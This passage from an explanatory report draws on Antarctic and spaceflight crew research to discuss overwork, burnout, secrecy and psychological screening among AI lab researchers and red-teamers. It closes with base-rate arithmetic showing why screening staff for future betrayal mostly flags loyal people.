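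The evidence for displacement is mainly a correlation. When crew members reported more tension and worse moods, they also rated their supervisors on the ground as less supportive. Displacement would explain this, but unhelpful supervisors could also have made the crew tense. Most of Kanas's other predictions about how tension and cohesion would change during the Mir missions failed, so displacement is the part of the theory that has held up best.

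Astronauts' own accounts have the same ambiguity. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001), a review of astronaut health care, notes that astronauts and cosmonauts found it harder to get along with mission control than with each other. Jerry Linenger, an American who spent almost five months on Mir, became so frustrated that he stopped talking to controllers after the first month. He blamed poor communications and a lack of support from the ground. He may have been displacing other tensions, or the support may really have been bad.

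Vadim Gushin's group at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow studies the same relationship by counting what crews talk about. In *The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023) classified more than 160,000 statements by 15 cosmonauts on the International Space Station. On days with a heavy workload, the cosmonauts expressed negative emotions five times as often as on ordinary days and confronted mission control more than four times as often.

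Those increases occurred partly because the cosmonauts talked more. They made more than twice as many statements on heavy days, including many useful reports about how the work was going. But negative emotion and confrontation also roughly doubled as a share of everything they said. Mission control sets much of the schedule, so an overworked cosmonaut has good reason to complain to it.

Other studies have found the same hostility, sometimes between crew members as well. In *Crew Tension during a Space Station Simulation* (2001), three people spent 135 days in a replica of Mir. They became aggressive toward mission control about midway through, and by the final weeks they were in open conflict with each other and had excluded one member. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* followed an Antarctic crew with wearable sensors for ten months and found that subgroups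 formed and people became more suspicious, despite living close together.

Later research therefore supports fairly well Kanas and Gushin's observation that isolated crews come to resent the people directing them from outside. The claim that this resentment really comes from tension within the crew is much less certain.

### What crews stop reporting

An isolated crew may also tell outsiders less over time. Gushin's group examined this in SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated moon mission that kept six people in sealed chambers in Moscow. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the crew sent about 200 video messages in the first week but only 115 to 120 a week near the end. The later messages also contained fewer mentions of problems and fewer requests.

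For most of the mission, messages took five minutes each way, which might have discouraged contact. In the first and last ten days, the crew could phone mission control without a delay. They made 320 calls in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in total, and 34 in the last ten, lasting 77 minutes.

The fall in communication could be a good sign. Supolkina and colleagues suggest that the crew had fewer questions as it learned how the equipment worked and how to fix things without help. The crew also became more united about work, and its members began to describe each other as more like themselves.

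During Mars-500, however, the same shift toward independence sometimes left mission control with too little information to decide well or give practical advice, because the crew told controllers less about its problems and made more decisions alone. The review *Cognitive Neuroscience in Space* also raises the concern that people on the ground could lose an accurate sense of what is happening on board during long missions.

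Researchers can't tell from message counts whether the crew solved a problem or kept it to itself. They would need an independent record of everything that went wrong. Gushin's group also raises the possibility of groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. This worry is reasonable for a crew that is growing more alike and talking less to outsiders, but SIRIUS-19 didn't test whether the crew's decisions got worse, and a single crew of six would be too small a sample to settle the question.

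### When strain affected missions

NASA's *Behavioral Health Mishaps* (2023), a brief for spacecraft and mission designers, lists cases in which strain affected operations. Fatigue cut short a spacewalk on Gemini 11. The crew of Skylab 4 told mission control that an overloaded schedule was wearing them out and leading to mistakes. On one shuttle flight, a crew member became so despondent after an experiment failed that the others feared a dangerous act, such as an attempt to open a hatch. NASA later fitted locks to the shuttle's hatches.

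The brief also lists Soviet missions that ended early. Depression may have contributed to one evacuation from Salyut 7 in 1985, and conflict between crew members reportedly contributed to other early endings. Each entry is only a line or two long, and the list is not a fully reliable count. For example, it includes Soyuz 21 and Salyut 5 as separate cases, although Soyuz 21 was the spacecraft that took the crew to Salyut 5.

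Serious failures seem to be rare. The Institute of Medicine found in 2001 that no recent American or Russian mission had failed because of behavioral problems. Both the institute and NASA warn that astronauts are reluctant to report such problems, so some may have gone unrecorded.

The most useful case for an AI lab may be that of an astronaut on the International Space Station who described making a couple of small mistakes while very tired, and added that "the ground caught the mistake and helped me out". Fatigue did no lasting harm because somebody else was checking the work. That protection weakens if a crew stops telling the ground what it is doing, or stops listening when the ground objects.

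### Trusting a test result or delaying a release

None of the studies described here included AI teams, so applying their findings to research decisions is an inference, and that inference is stronger for some decisions than for others.

Suppose a team is about to release a model, and the last safety test finds no dangerous behavior. The team would need two more days to find out whether the model doesn't have the problem or the test missed it. Deciding whether to spend those two days is very different from matching symbols to digits in the cognitive tests, which have correct answers that people reach in seconds. The team may not learn for months whether it chose well, and a researcher with excellent attention could still fail to ask whether the safety test was any good.

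The balloon test is the closest of the tests to a release decision, and the astronauts became more cautious on it, but a tired AI team wouldn't necessarily delay a release. Dev and colleagues cite earlier studies that found less risk-taking during social isolation and fatigue, but also a spaceflight study that found more. It's also unclear which choice would feel cautious to the team, since people who fear that a less careful competitor will release first may see delay as the bigger risk.

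The sleep findings probably apply most directly, because they come from ordinary healthy adults and don't depend on isolation. Two weeks of six-hour nights before a launch would closely match one of Van Dongen's conditions. Sleep loss is most likely to harm the routine work behind the decision, such as noticing that a script skipped half of the test cases. Astronauts stayed accurate by working more slowly, but a team with a fixed release date may not be able to slow down. A team member's saying they feel fine is weak evidence that their work is unaffected.

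The findings on mission control apply less directly. Like a controller, a reviewer who asks for a delay creates extra work for tired people and doesn't share their long nights. The team might dismiss a sound objection as more interference. Compartments could make this worse by limiting who can see the result, perhaps to the people who built the test and want it to be right.

Reviewers at a lab who have access have an advantage over mission control because they can read the logs and rerun the test themselves, without waiting for the team to report a problem. But they will learn of a researcher's private doubt about the test, or a check that someone meant to finish and didn't, only if somebody mentions it. If a team reports fewer problems as a release approaches, the reviewer should ask what happened to the earlier ones before concluding that the team has solved them.

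## What is known about strain among AI researchers

Nobody has published measurements of AI researchers' sleep, so it is unclear whether lack of sleep is a problem in AI labs. Polar and space researchers, by contrast, have studied crews for decades using questionnaires, motion sensors and reaction tests. The evidence on strain among AI researchers consists of press interviews, a few public resignations, some personal accounts and one small survey of a much broader group. This shows that some people in the field are badly strained, but not how many.

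### Working hours at the labs

In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's summary, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC.

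A 90-hour week means working almost 13 hours a day with no days off. Someone working those hours could still sleep seven hours a night, but only by giving up nearly everything else. Several weeks of such hours could easily produce the kind of sleep debt Van Dongen's volunteers built up.

Earlier reports give similar numbers. Futurism, citing WIRED interviews, reported that people at OpenAI were working up to 80 hours a week in mid-2025. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that top AI researchers were working 100 hours a week, but adds that this seemed limited to a small group of highly paid experts.

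None of these reports gives an average, and they may overstate typical hours. Reporters look for striking cases, people who are unhappy with their hours have more reason to talk, and people tend to overestimate long working weeks when they recall them. Hours also vary a lot within the industry. The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at an AI startup, except during intense release periods.

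Some staff also have little say over what they work on. Meta employees told the BBC that the company moved people onto AI teams with little warning, which workers called being "drafted". One former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May and has slept better since, said that the company had shifted computing resources to AI projects and that engineers on other teams often worked through the night to deal with the resulting failures.

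AI tools haven't clearly reduced the workload. UC Berkeley researchers followed hundreds of workers at an American technology company for eight months and found that those using AI worked faster, took on more tasks and kept working later into the day. An engineering director at Google had predicted that AI would allow a four-day week by 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* recalls.

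In the clearest example of a company-wide break, OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off in July 2025 to recharge. Gizmodo called it "a strategic retreat" in a fight over talent, because Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers at the time. OpenAI may have wanted both to rest its staff and to keep them, since exhausted people are easier to hire away. A shared week off has the advantage over ordinary vacation that no colleagues are at work sending messages. But it doesn't change working conditions during the rest of the year, and OpenAI hasn't published anything on whether people came back less tired.

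### Researchers who left because of their health

Hieu Pham, a Vietnamese AI researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 after about seven months. He wrote on X that he was "burnt out", could hardly believe he was saying it, and found his condition "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous" (quoted in Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout*, 2026). He planned to recover in Vietnam with his family. He also described his time at OpenAI and at his previous employer, xAI, as a once-in-a-lifetime experience.

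Pham's post is good evidence that he was seriously unwell and that he thought the work had contributed. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI in particular, because he had come from another demanding lab and may have arrived tired. A research scientist at Google recognized the description, replying that "it takes an insane toll when you are under enormous pressure to perform", according to NDTV's *Indian Scientist At Google Speaks Out After OpenAI Techie Quits*.

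Other departures are harder to interpret. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, The Information reported that she was going back to OpenAI. If so, the strain came from being a co-founder rather than from frontier research itself.

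In April 2026 Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, took several weeks of medical leave after a relapse of a chronic illness. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she told staff that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies throughout her time at the company to stay focused on the job. Her memo shows that a senior person with every means of getting care can still put it off for work, though nothing suggests that the job caused her illness.

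These people are all prominent enough for their departures to make the news. Unknown engineers who quit for the same reason, or who are just as exhausted but stay, usually leave no public record.

### The survey that comes closest

No lab appears to have published a survey of burnout or distress among its staff in 2025 or 2026, and no outside researcher appears to have carried one out. The nearest academic work covers software professionals in general. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) measured burnout among developers who were adopting AI tools, and *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) asked about emotional exhaustion, career insecurity and competitive pressure. Most of these people use AI models at work rather than build them.

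Labs already survey their researchers about topics other than strain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that Anthropic published an internal survey result on whether its model Claude Opus 4.5 could fully replace a junior researcher. A few questions about sleep and exhaustion would be easy to add, although staff would need to trust that their managers couldn't trace the answers back to them.

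The closest thing to a survey of the field comes from Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org. In 2026 his team surveyed people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), on animal welfare, and on building the community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were 25 to 45 years old, and they had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

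Greenberg described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on high-impact careers:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% |
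| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The median respondent picked six psychological challenges from a list, but very few appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. The difference is probably partly because a list of problems picks up mild and passing ones, as with the winter crews at McMurdo. Greenberg also noted that burnout can mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

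The 59% burnout figure describes the survey's respondents and can't be generalized to all lab researchers, because the respondents chose to take part. A survey about psychological challenges is likely to attract people who have them, which would raise the figure. The figure could also be too low, since the most exhausted people may have had no time for a survey or may already have left the field. Some respondents also dropped out partway through. Even a random sample of 60 to 110 people would leave the burnout figure uncertain by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points in either direction, and nobody can calculate how much self-selection adds to that.

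Another problem is that Greenberg gave only combined figures, without separating people who work on AI from those who work on factory farming, or lab employees from people at small charities. A campaigner against factory farming may feel guilty about taking a weekend off, but has no model release deadline to meet and no compartment rules to follow. Combined figures from a larger sample with the same mix still wouldn't describe AI researchers.

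Trouble switching off from work was the most common complaint in the survey, so it may be worth asking lab staff about it. An employer who counted only sick days or diagnoses would miss it.

### Fear of catastrophe or ordinary overwork

People in AI safety disagree about why so many of them are strained, and some blame the subject itself. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, talked to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They described patients in a constant low-grade state of emergency, who check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down because a disaster may be close. The work can also be thrilling at first, since it offers a sense of purpose and a community that shares that purpose.

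Others think the causes are more ordinary. Early-career academics also work long hours, compete for status and move between insecure jobs, and many of them are unhappy even though they don't believe their research could end the world. In an international survey of postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, about half had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. That is close to the 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered cutting back or leaving, though the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. People may prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their work rather than on bad management, which is some reason to take the ordinary explanation seriously.

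AI safety is a less secure field than some people who object to comparing it with academia think. They argue that academia is short of money and permanent jobs while AI safety is well funded, so if the two groups are equally strained, something else must be weighing on people in AI safety. But many people enter the field through fellowships lasting a few months, then apply for a grant or another fellowship. If anything, they are less settled than a postdoc with a two-year contract.

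Staff at frontier labs are very well paid and can often find another job quickly, so job insecurity is a weaker reason to expect strain among them, although a harsh performance review can still end a job suddenly. Their long hours are a stronger reason.

The two explanations also overlap, because the belief that the team's work could prevent a catastrophe may both cause distress directly and help to produce the long hours. In a team that believes this, working all weekend looks admirable and going home looks selfish. Greenberg described people "competing over who can grind themselves the hardest". Rodriguez admitted that she wanted people to admire her for working hard, although she had told herself she did it purely for the impact.

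A good test of whether fear of catastrophe causes strain would compare people who work similar hours but differ in how much they fear a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described a difference of this kind when he resigned in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race". If he is right, and this fear is the main cause of strain, people at Anthropic should be more distressed than people doing similar jobs at OpenAI.

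There is no data to check this. The accounts from lab staff mostly concern workload and pressure to perform, and they come from both companies, which slightly favors the ordinary explanation. But the BBC was asking about working conditions, and someone who lies awake worrying about human extinction might not mention it in that interview.

The source of the strain affects what kind of help would work. Shorter hours would relieve someone who is overworked, but might give someone who fears a catastrophe more time to think about it. Greenberg also warned that weighing the evidence for and against a fear, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy, does not help people who have already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real.

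### People who test models with disturbing material

For some people, the distressing part of the job is the content they work with. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. They may have to pose as a white supremacist or test whether the model will write sexual material about children. When they succeed, they document the output and start again.

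Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming carries risks that viewing harmful material does not. The team, mostly from Northwestern University with one member from Microsoft Research, points out that a content moderator reviews material others have made, whereas a red-teamer helps create it. Testers may therefore suffer moral injury, which is guilt or shame at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs.

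Pendse and colleagues cite interviews that provide some direct evidence of strain. Testers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to threats. The better they were at the job, the worse they felt about themselves, apparently because success depended on thinking like someone they despised. This is unusual, since competence normally protects people from feeling bad about their work.

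The rest of the argument is by analogy. Pendse and colleagues mention actors who took on the symptoms of characters they had played, and a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still measurable when the learner communicated only through text, which is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. A short experiment like this can show that fictional harm is upsetting, but not that months of exposure to it cause lasting illness.

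By contrast, Anthropic's testers reported feeling positive about the work when they answered its well-being questionnaires. Pendse and colleagues accept that result but note that other testers have had much worse experiences. The groups may have seen different material or received different support, and people may answer a company's own study more cheerfully than they would an outside interviewer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of this work, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* adds proposals rather than new measurements. The risk to testers is therefore plausible, and a few have clearly been harmed, but nobody knows how common such harm is.

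Secrecy may add to the strain. Testers, many of them contractors without health benefits, often sign nondisclosure agreements because the weaknesses they find could help an attacker. Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not prohibit testers from discussing how the work felt. But a tester who isn't sure what the agreement allows may well not talk about it with anyone.

### Secrecy and breakdown around MIRI and CFAR

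Jessica Taylor was a researcher from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI. Her 2021 essay, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, describes that period and the social circle MIRI shared with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. The essay is a rare first-hand account of a small AI research team working under strict secrecy, though MIRI was never a frontier lab.

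Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone on a secret project to reveal that it existed. An executive would put people in touch if their projects were similar. The rule resembled the compartments at RAND's level 5, but MIRI applied it among a small group of colleagues and friends.

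People around Taylor also discouraged her from publishing a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that public discussion could bring it sooner and make it more dangerous. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed she was destroying the world with her mind. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months. She sees a connection between the episode and more than a year of being encouraged to think that a blog post might help destroy the world. She also reports at least three other psychiatric hospitalizations in the immediate circle around the two groups, including that of at least one other person who had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

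Nate Soares, who led MIRI when the essay appeared, replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognized some of the conversations she described and thought she had misunderstood him. For example, he thought she had presented his best concrete idea so far as a firm plan. His reply doesn't address the secrecy rule.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed the cause of Taylor's breakdown, attributing it to the influence of a collaborator who no longer worked at MIRI. Many readers evidently sided with him, as the vote score of Taylor's first essay fell from above 200 to 61 after he commented. Taylor responded with a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards*. In the discussion of that essay, she maintained that her professional environment had contributed quite a lot, while a critic called many of her claims "rooted in truth,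 but weirdly distorted".

These accounts cannot establish the cause. Taylor reports that she took psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several psychological problems at once, and that she lost days of sleep. Either could help bring on psychosis. She wrote her essay four years later and modeled it on another person's account of a different organization, which may have shaped what she remembered. The other hospitalizations are hard to interpret without knowing how many people belonged to the circle, because psychotic illnesses often begin in early adulthood and any large group of young adults can be expected to include some cases.

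Taylor describes secrecy combined with two other pressures. The people around her believed that careless talk could endanger everyone, and many of her friends came from the same small community. If she began to doubt her own thinking, she had few people outside the group who could understand her worries and help her check it. Secrecy alone is unlikely to explain what happened, since people in classified government jobs follow similar rules for whole careers and most of them stay well. A frontier lab that strictly compartmentalized its information and housed its safety researchers together could reproduce all three conditions.

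Even the public argument discouraged openness. Soares worried that answering at all would make people think they couldn't criticize a former employer without the employer stepping in. Taylor wrote that fear was the main reason she had said little in public about her time at MIRI until 2021.

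## What screening before entry can and cannot predict

A lab worried about breakdowns like those around MIRI might try to hire only people who can stand secrecy and pressure, and hope that the same interviews and tests would keep out spies. The US Navy began psychiatric screening of its Antarctic winter crews in the late 1950s, and researchers have since compared assessments of candidates with how they later did in Antarctica. These comparisons give a fair idea of how much a lab could learn about someone before hiring them.

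### How the Navy chose its winter crews

Select-out screening rejects candidates who have a disqualifying condition. Select-in screening then chooses, from those who remain, the people who seem likely to do well. A mechanic with no psychiatric illness would pass select-out screening, but he may still be hard to live with in a small station for eight months.

Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, in *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, describe how the Navy assessed its candidates in the 1960s and early 1970s:

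1. Doctors checked that each volunteer was medically fit.
2. Navy psychologists and psychiatrists assessed him using a standard procedure. He answered questions about his history, a 133-item survey of his attitudes and personality, and a questionnaire on how much company, control and affection he gave and wanted.
3. The Navy disqualified men with a history of psychiatric disorder, men who were currently distressed, and men who seemed likely to become ill or perform badly.
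4. At the end of the winter, each crew member named the five crewmates who were best at their jobs, the five calmest and the five easiest to get along with. Supervisors rated the same qualities.

The fourth step allowed researchers to check whether the answers from the second had predicted anything.

Picano and Holland (2024), in *Behavioral health and Performance*, describe how NASA uses a psychiatric interview to establish whether an applicant meets medical standards, and separately rates suitability from 1 to 5, covering qualities such as teamwork, self-control and adaptability. Since 2013, the rating has drawn partly on exercises in which assessors watch applicants work together. Over two rounds of selection, NASA judged 15 finalists to have low suitability, nine of whom preliminary interviews had missed. A lab that relied on interviews alone might also miss many such applicants, although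 "low suitability" here is NASA's own judgment rather than evidence of poor performance in space.

### The Navy's early claim of success

*Navy Psychiatric Assessment Program in the Antarctic* (1962) reported no documented case of psychotic illness in the program's first five years. Six men had gone on the sick list for psychiatric reasons, but only one of them, who had a personality disorder, had been through the assessment. The article concluded that screening appeared to be keeping out men who would have become seriously ill.

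The strength of this evidence depends on how many men wintered without screening. If they were a small minority, their share of the cases, five of six, is striking. But if half of the men had gone unscreened, five or more of the six cases would fall among them by chance about one time in nine. Psychosis is also rare enough among healthy working men that a few small crews might well have had no cases even without screening.

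The article's conclusions about performance were more cautious. The psychiatrists' predictions correlated with how well the men later worked, but the data had several limitations. By 1962 the assessors had also changed their criteria. They considered job competence most important and the makeup of the small group second. Extreme rigidity was the only neurotic trait they thought disqualifying in itself.

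A Navy report from later in the decade, *Mental Health Problems in Antarctica*, found that the link between screening information and emotional adjustment varied with a man's occupation, the time of year and how adjustment was measured. It would be hard to base a hiring rule on predictors this inconsistent.

### Disorders among people who passed

According to Palinkas, about 5% of American winterers have had symptoms that met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder and were severe enough to need clinical help, although the program requires psychiatric screening before winter. He notes that this is no higher than the rate one might expect in the general US population, but a group that has passed screening ought to be healthier than one that hasn't. Screening may have removed few of the people who were going to become ill, or it may have removed many of them and isolation then made some healthy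 people ill, and the 5% figure fits both explanations.

A Korean study is easier to interpret because the psychiatric evaluation rejected nobody. In *Mood and Sleep Status and Mental Disorders During Prolonged Winter-Over Residence*, Kang, Cho and colleagues followed 88 people who each spent a year at one of two Korean stations between 2017 and 2020. None had a disorder when they were evaluated before departure. Each person completed a long personality inventory and had about three hours of interviews and tests with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist, including a structured diagnostic interview and an inkblot test.

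In mid-April, early in the Antarctic winter, psychiatrists interviewed everyone again by video and diagnosed seven people. Three had insomnia, two had adjustment disorder (an unusually strong reaction to a stressful change), one had depression and one had alcohol use disorder. None of the seven was seriously impaired at work. By late August only one crew member had a diagnosis, which was insomnia.

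Psychiatrists had evaluated all seven crew members thoroughly in September and cleared them. This doesn't mean the psychiatrists did a bad job, since the crew members may have been healthy then. They became ill in a new setting and recovered there, some of them perhaps with the help of medication or light therapy from the station doctor. An employer would have helped them more by checking on them in April than by questioning them harder before they left.

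Kang and colleagues report that some of these disorders were more common than in the general Korean population. But psychiatrists interviewed every crew member twice during the winter, and those interviews would detect mild cases that nobody notices at home.

People can also pass screening while they have symptoms of depression. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a Japanese study, found that 16 of 91 expedition members reached the threshold for mild depression on a questionnaire before they traveled, even though Japan selects only basically healthy people for the winter. The researchers left those 16 out of the analysis because they wanted to study how healthy people become depressed. Unfortunately, this also removed the people who, according to American research, were most likely to struggle.

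### Traits that predicted the reverse

American researchers followed 100 men and 19 women through the 1989 winter at McMurdo and the South Pole. Personality, ways of coping and social support were all related to how depressed people were at the time. But only two of the measures taken before departure predicted depression late in the winter: how depressed people already were and how satisfied they were with their social support. When the researchers considered the two together, only existing depression still predicted later depression.

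Palinkas concludes that the conditions at a station influence people more than their stable traits do. Ways of coping that work at home may also fail there. Someone who gets through a bad week by seeing old friends can't do that at the South Pole.

Screening itself may make traits look less important than they are, though. If psychologists have already turned away the most anxious applicants, the remaining crew members are all fairly calm, and the small differences between them may not predict much. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best on a professional basketball team, even though it helps players get onto one.

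The larger study covered 657 men who wintered at eight stations between 1963 and 1974. Some of their answers at screening predicted how crewmates and supervisors rated them later, but about half of the links ran opposite to what researchers had expected:

| Answers at screening | Ratings after the winter | As expected? |
|---|---|---|
| High boredom | Worse at the job, less stable, harder to get along with, worse overall | Yes |
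| Liked optimistic friends | More stable, easier to get along with | Yes |
| Liked to control others | Better leader | Yes |
| Absentminded | Worse leader | Yes |
| High need for achievement | Harder to get along with | No |
| High need for order | Less stable, worse leader | No |
| Highly motivated | Worse leader | No |
| Liked efficient friends | Less stable | No |
| Wanted affection from others | Worse at the job, less stable, harder to get along with, worse overall | No |

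Palinkas and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the surprising results. A man who badly wanted to finish a project on time had to put up with broken equipment, late messages and supplies that nobody could find, and the men who adapted best were those who lowered their expectations. Someone who wanted affection was living with people who mostly wanted to be left alone.

Some of these links may be flukes. The screening produced 26 scores for traits and needs, and comparing each with five ratings gives 130 possible links. Chance alone would make six or seven of them look statistically significant. The table contains 17, so most are probably real, but it isn't possible to tell which ones.

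Frontier labs hire people for ambition and drive. Those qualities probably help in an ordinary office, but they might cause more trouble in a lab with strict compartments, where a researcher in a hurry has to wait for two people to approve a file transfer. A study of men at polar stations half a century ago is a reason to doubt that anyone can guess from common sense which traits will suit an unfamiliar kind of work, though it doesn't justify turning down ambitious applicants.

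### Whether screening prevented worse

Supporters of screening can reply that all of these studies record only its failures. If the Navy rejected a man who would have had a breakdown at the South Pole, he doesn't appear in any of the figures. Palinkas still favors screening. A review he worked on recommends making it more rigorous, according to USC Dworak-Peck, his university's school of social work, although he adds that many people who cope badly have no history of mental disorder.

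Astronauts probably provide the best evidence for selection. Picano and Holland call it NASA's most important measure against psychological problems, and they list conditions that nobody has reported in space, including major depression, mania and panic attacks. But we can't credit selection alone for the lack of reports, because astronauts also get support in flight and are reluctant to admit to problems.

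A proper test of screening would require sending some rejected candidates, chosen at random, and seeing how they did. No responsible program would do this to people who might then be stuck for months. The Navy's hospital records cannot replace such a test. *A Longitudinal Study of Personality and Disease Incidence Among Antarctic Winter-Over Volunteers* (Palinkas, Stern and Holbrook, 1986) compared only men who had passed the screening, so its results do not show the effects of rejecting people.

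NASA has selected nobody with a low suitability rating since 2004, so it can't check whether such people would have done badly on recent missions.

*Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005) describes a British project, begun in 1999, in which researchers gave nine psychological tests to 290 applicants for British Antarctic bases but did not show the results to the people choosing the crews. The selectors relied on their professional judgment, so an applicant with poor scores could still go. Researchers can use this design to learn whether the tests add anything to what experienced selectors already notice, but not how the applicants whom the selectors rejected would have done.

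An AI lab could cheaply check whether a proposed test predicts anything by giving it to new hires who have already accepted their jobs, having an outside researcher keep the answers sealed, and comparing the scores with outcomes two years later. If the lab used the test to reject applicants, it would learn much less, because it couldn't observe how those applicants would have done.

### What happened at SANAE IV

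In 2025, an assault was alleged at SANAE IV, a South African station on an Antarctic cliff more than 4,000 km from home, where nine people were due to spend about 13 months. All of them had passed a demanding selection process. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment, which runs the station, said in *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica* that candidates must take an independent psychometric assessment before they can be interviewed. The department also looks at their technical skills, medical history and past relationships with other people. It reported that the assessments had raised no concerns.

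The team's ship left on February 1, 2025, and the department received a report of an assault on February 27. The department confirmed that the man accused had agreed to further psychological evaluation, expressed remorse and written a formal apology to the victim. It had begun a labor relations process over the alleged assault and was investigating an allegation of sexual harassment. It denied press reports of a sexual assault. Macao News reported that a government spokesperson told the BBC the alleged assault followed a dispute over a weather-dependent task that required a schedule change.

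The more alarming claims came from a team member's email to the authorities, which South Africa's *Sunday Times* said it had seen. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* quotes the email's description of the man's behavior as "deeply disturbing" and relays the newspaper's report of an alleged death threat. The department's statement doesn't mention a threat.

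Officials decided against an evacuation, and counselors worked with the team remotely almost every day. The labor relations process was still under way in late March (Modise, 2025), and the department does not appear to have announced an outcome since. SANAP's *s65 team* records that a relief team sailed from Cape Town on December 24.

A single case can't show how often screening fails, because the news doesn't cover uneventful winters. If the account of the dispute is right, it is also hard to see what test could have predicted it. A quarrel over a schedule, within a month of leaving port, depends on who is in charge and on the weather as well as on personality. The dispute fits the finding from NASA's pooled missions that stress seems to follow particular events.

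Tests of whether someone can cope with isolation may also fail to predict misconduct, because a person can be in excellent mental health and still harass colleagues. ABC News cites a 2022 report by the US National Science Foundation in which 59% of women in the American Antarctic program said they had experienced harassment or assault there.

A lab can send a difficult person home the same afternoon, so it has less need than a polar station to identify every such person in advance.

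### Two thousand staff and one test

Even a good test gives poor results when the condition it looks for is rare. The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears.

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of whom will one day betray it, and uses a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The test will flag 80% of those two, or 1.6 people on average. It will also flag 5% of the other 1,998, or about 100 loyal people. On average, fewer than two of the roughly 102 people flagged will be ones who go on to betray the lab.

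Now suppose the lab uses an equally accurate test to find people in serious distress, and that 100 of its 2,000 staff are. That 5% matches the rate of disorders among American winterers, though nobody knows the true figure for AI labs. The test correctly flags 80 people and wrongly flags 95 of the other 1,900, or 5%. Almost half of the 175 people flagged are in serious distress.

| | Will betray the lab | In serious distress |
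|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1.6 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99.9 | 95 |
| Missed | 0.4 | 20 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 1.6% | 46% |

The two tests are equally accurate, and their results differ only because distress is 50 times as common as betrayal in this example. For a base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the chance that a flag is correct is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags because almost everyone screened does not have the condition.

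Whether 46% is good enough depends on how the lab responds to a flag. If the lab privately offers help, it reaches 80 people who need it, and another 95 have a slightly awkward conversation they didn't need. If the lab takes away flagged people's access to sensitive work, it punishes 95 healthy people and gives everyone else a reason to lie on the next screening.

A 1.6% chance that a flagged person is a future traitor is too low for nearly any purpose. The lab would have to investigate about 62 loyal people for every future traitor it flagged, and there would still be a 36% chance that at least one of the two future traitors had passed the test. For half of the flags to be right, the test's specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%.

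The calculation is also generous. No known test predicts betrayal this well, and people who answer falsely make any questionnaire less sensitive.

### The same problem with lie detectors

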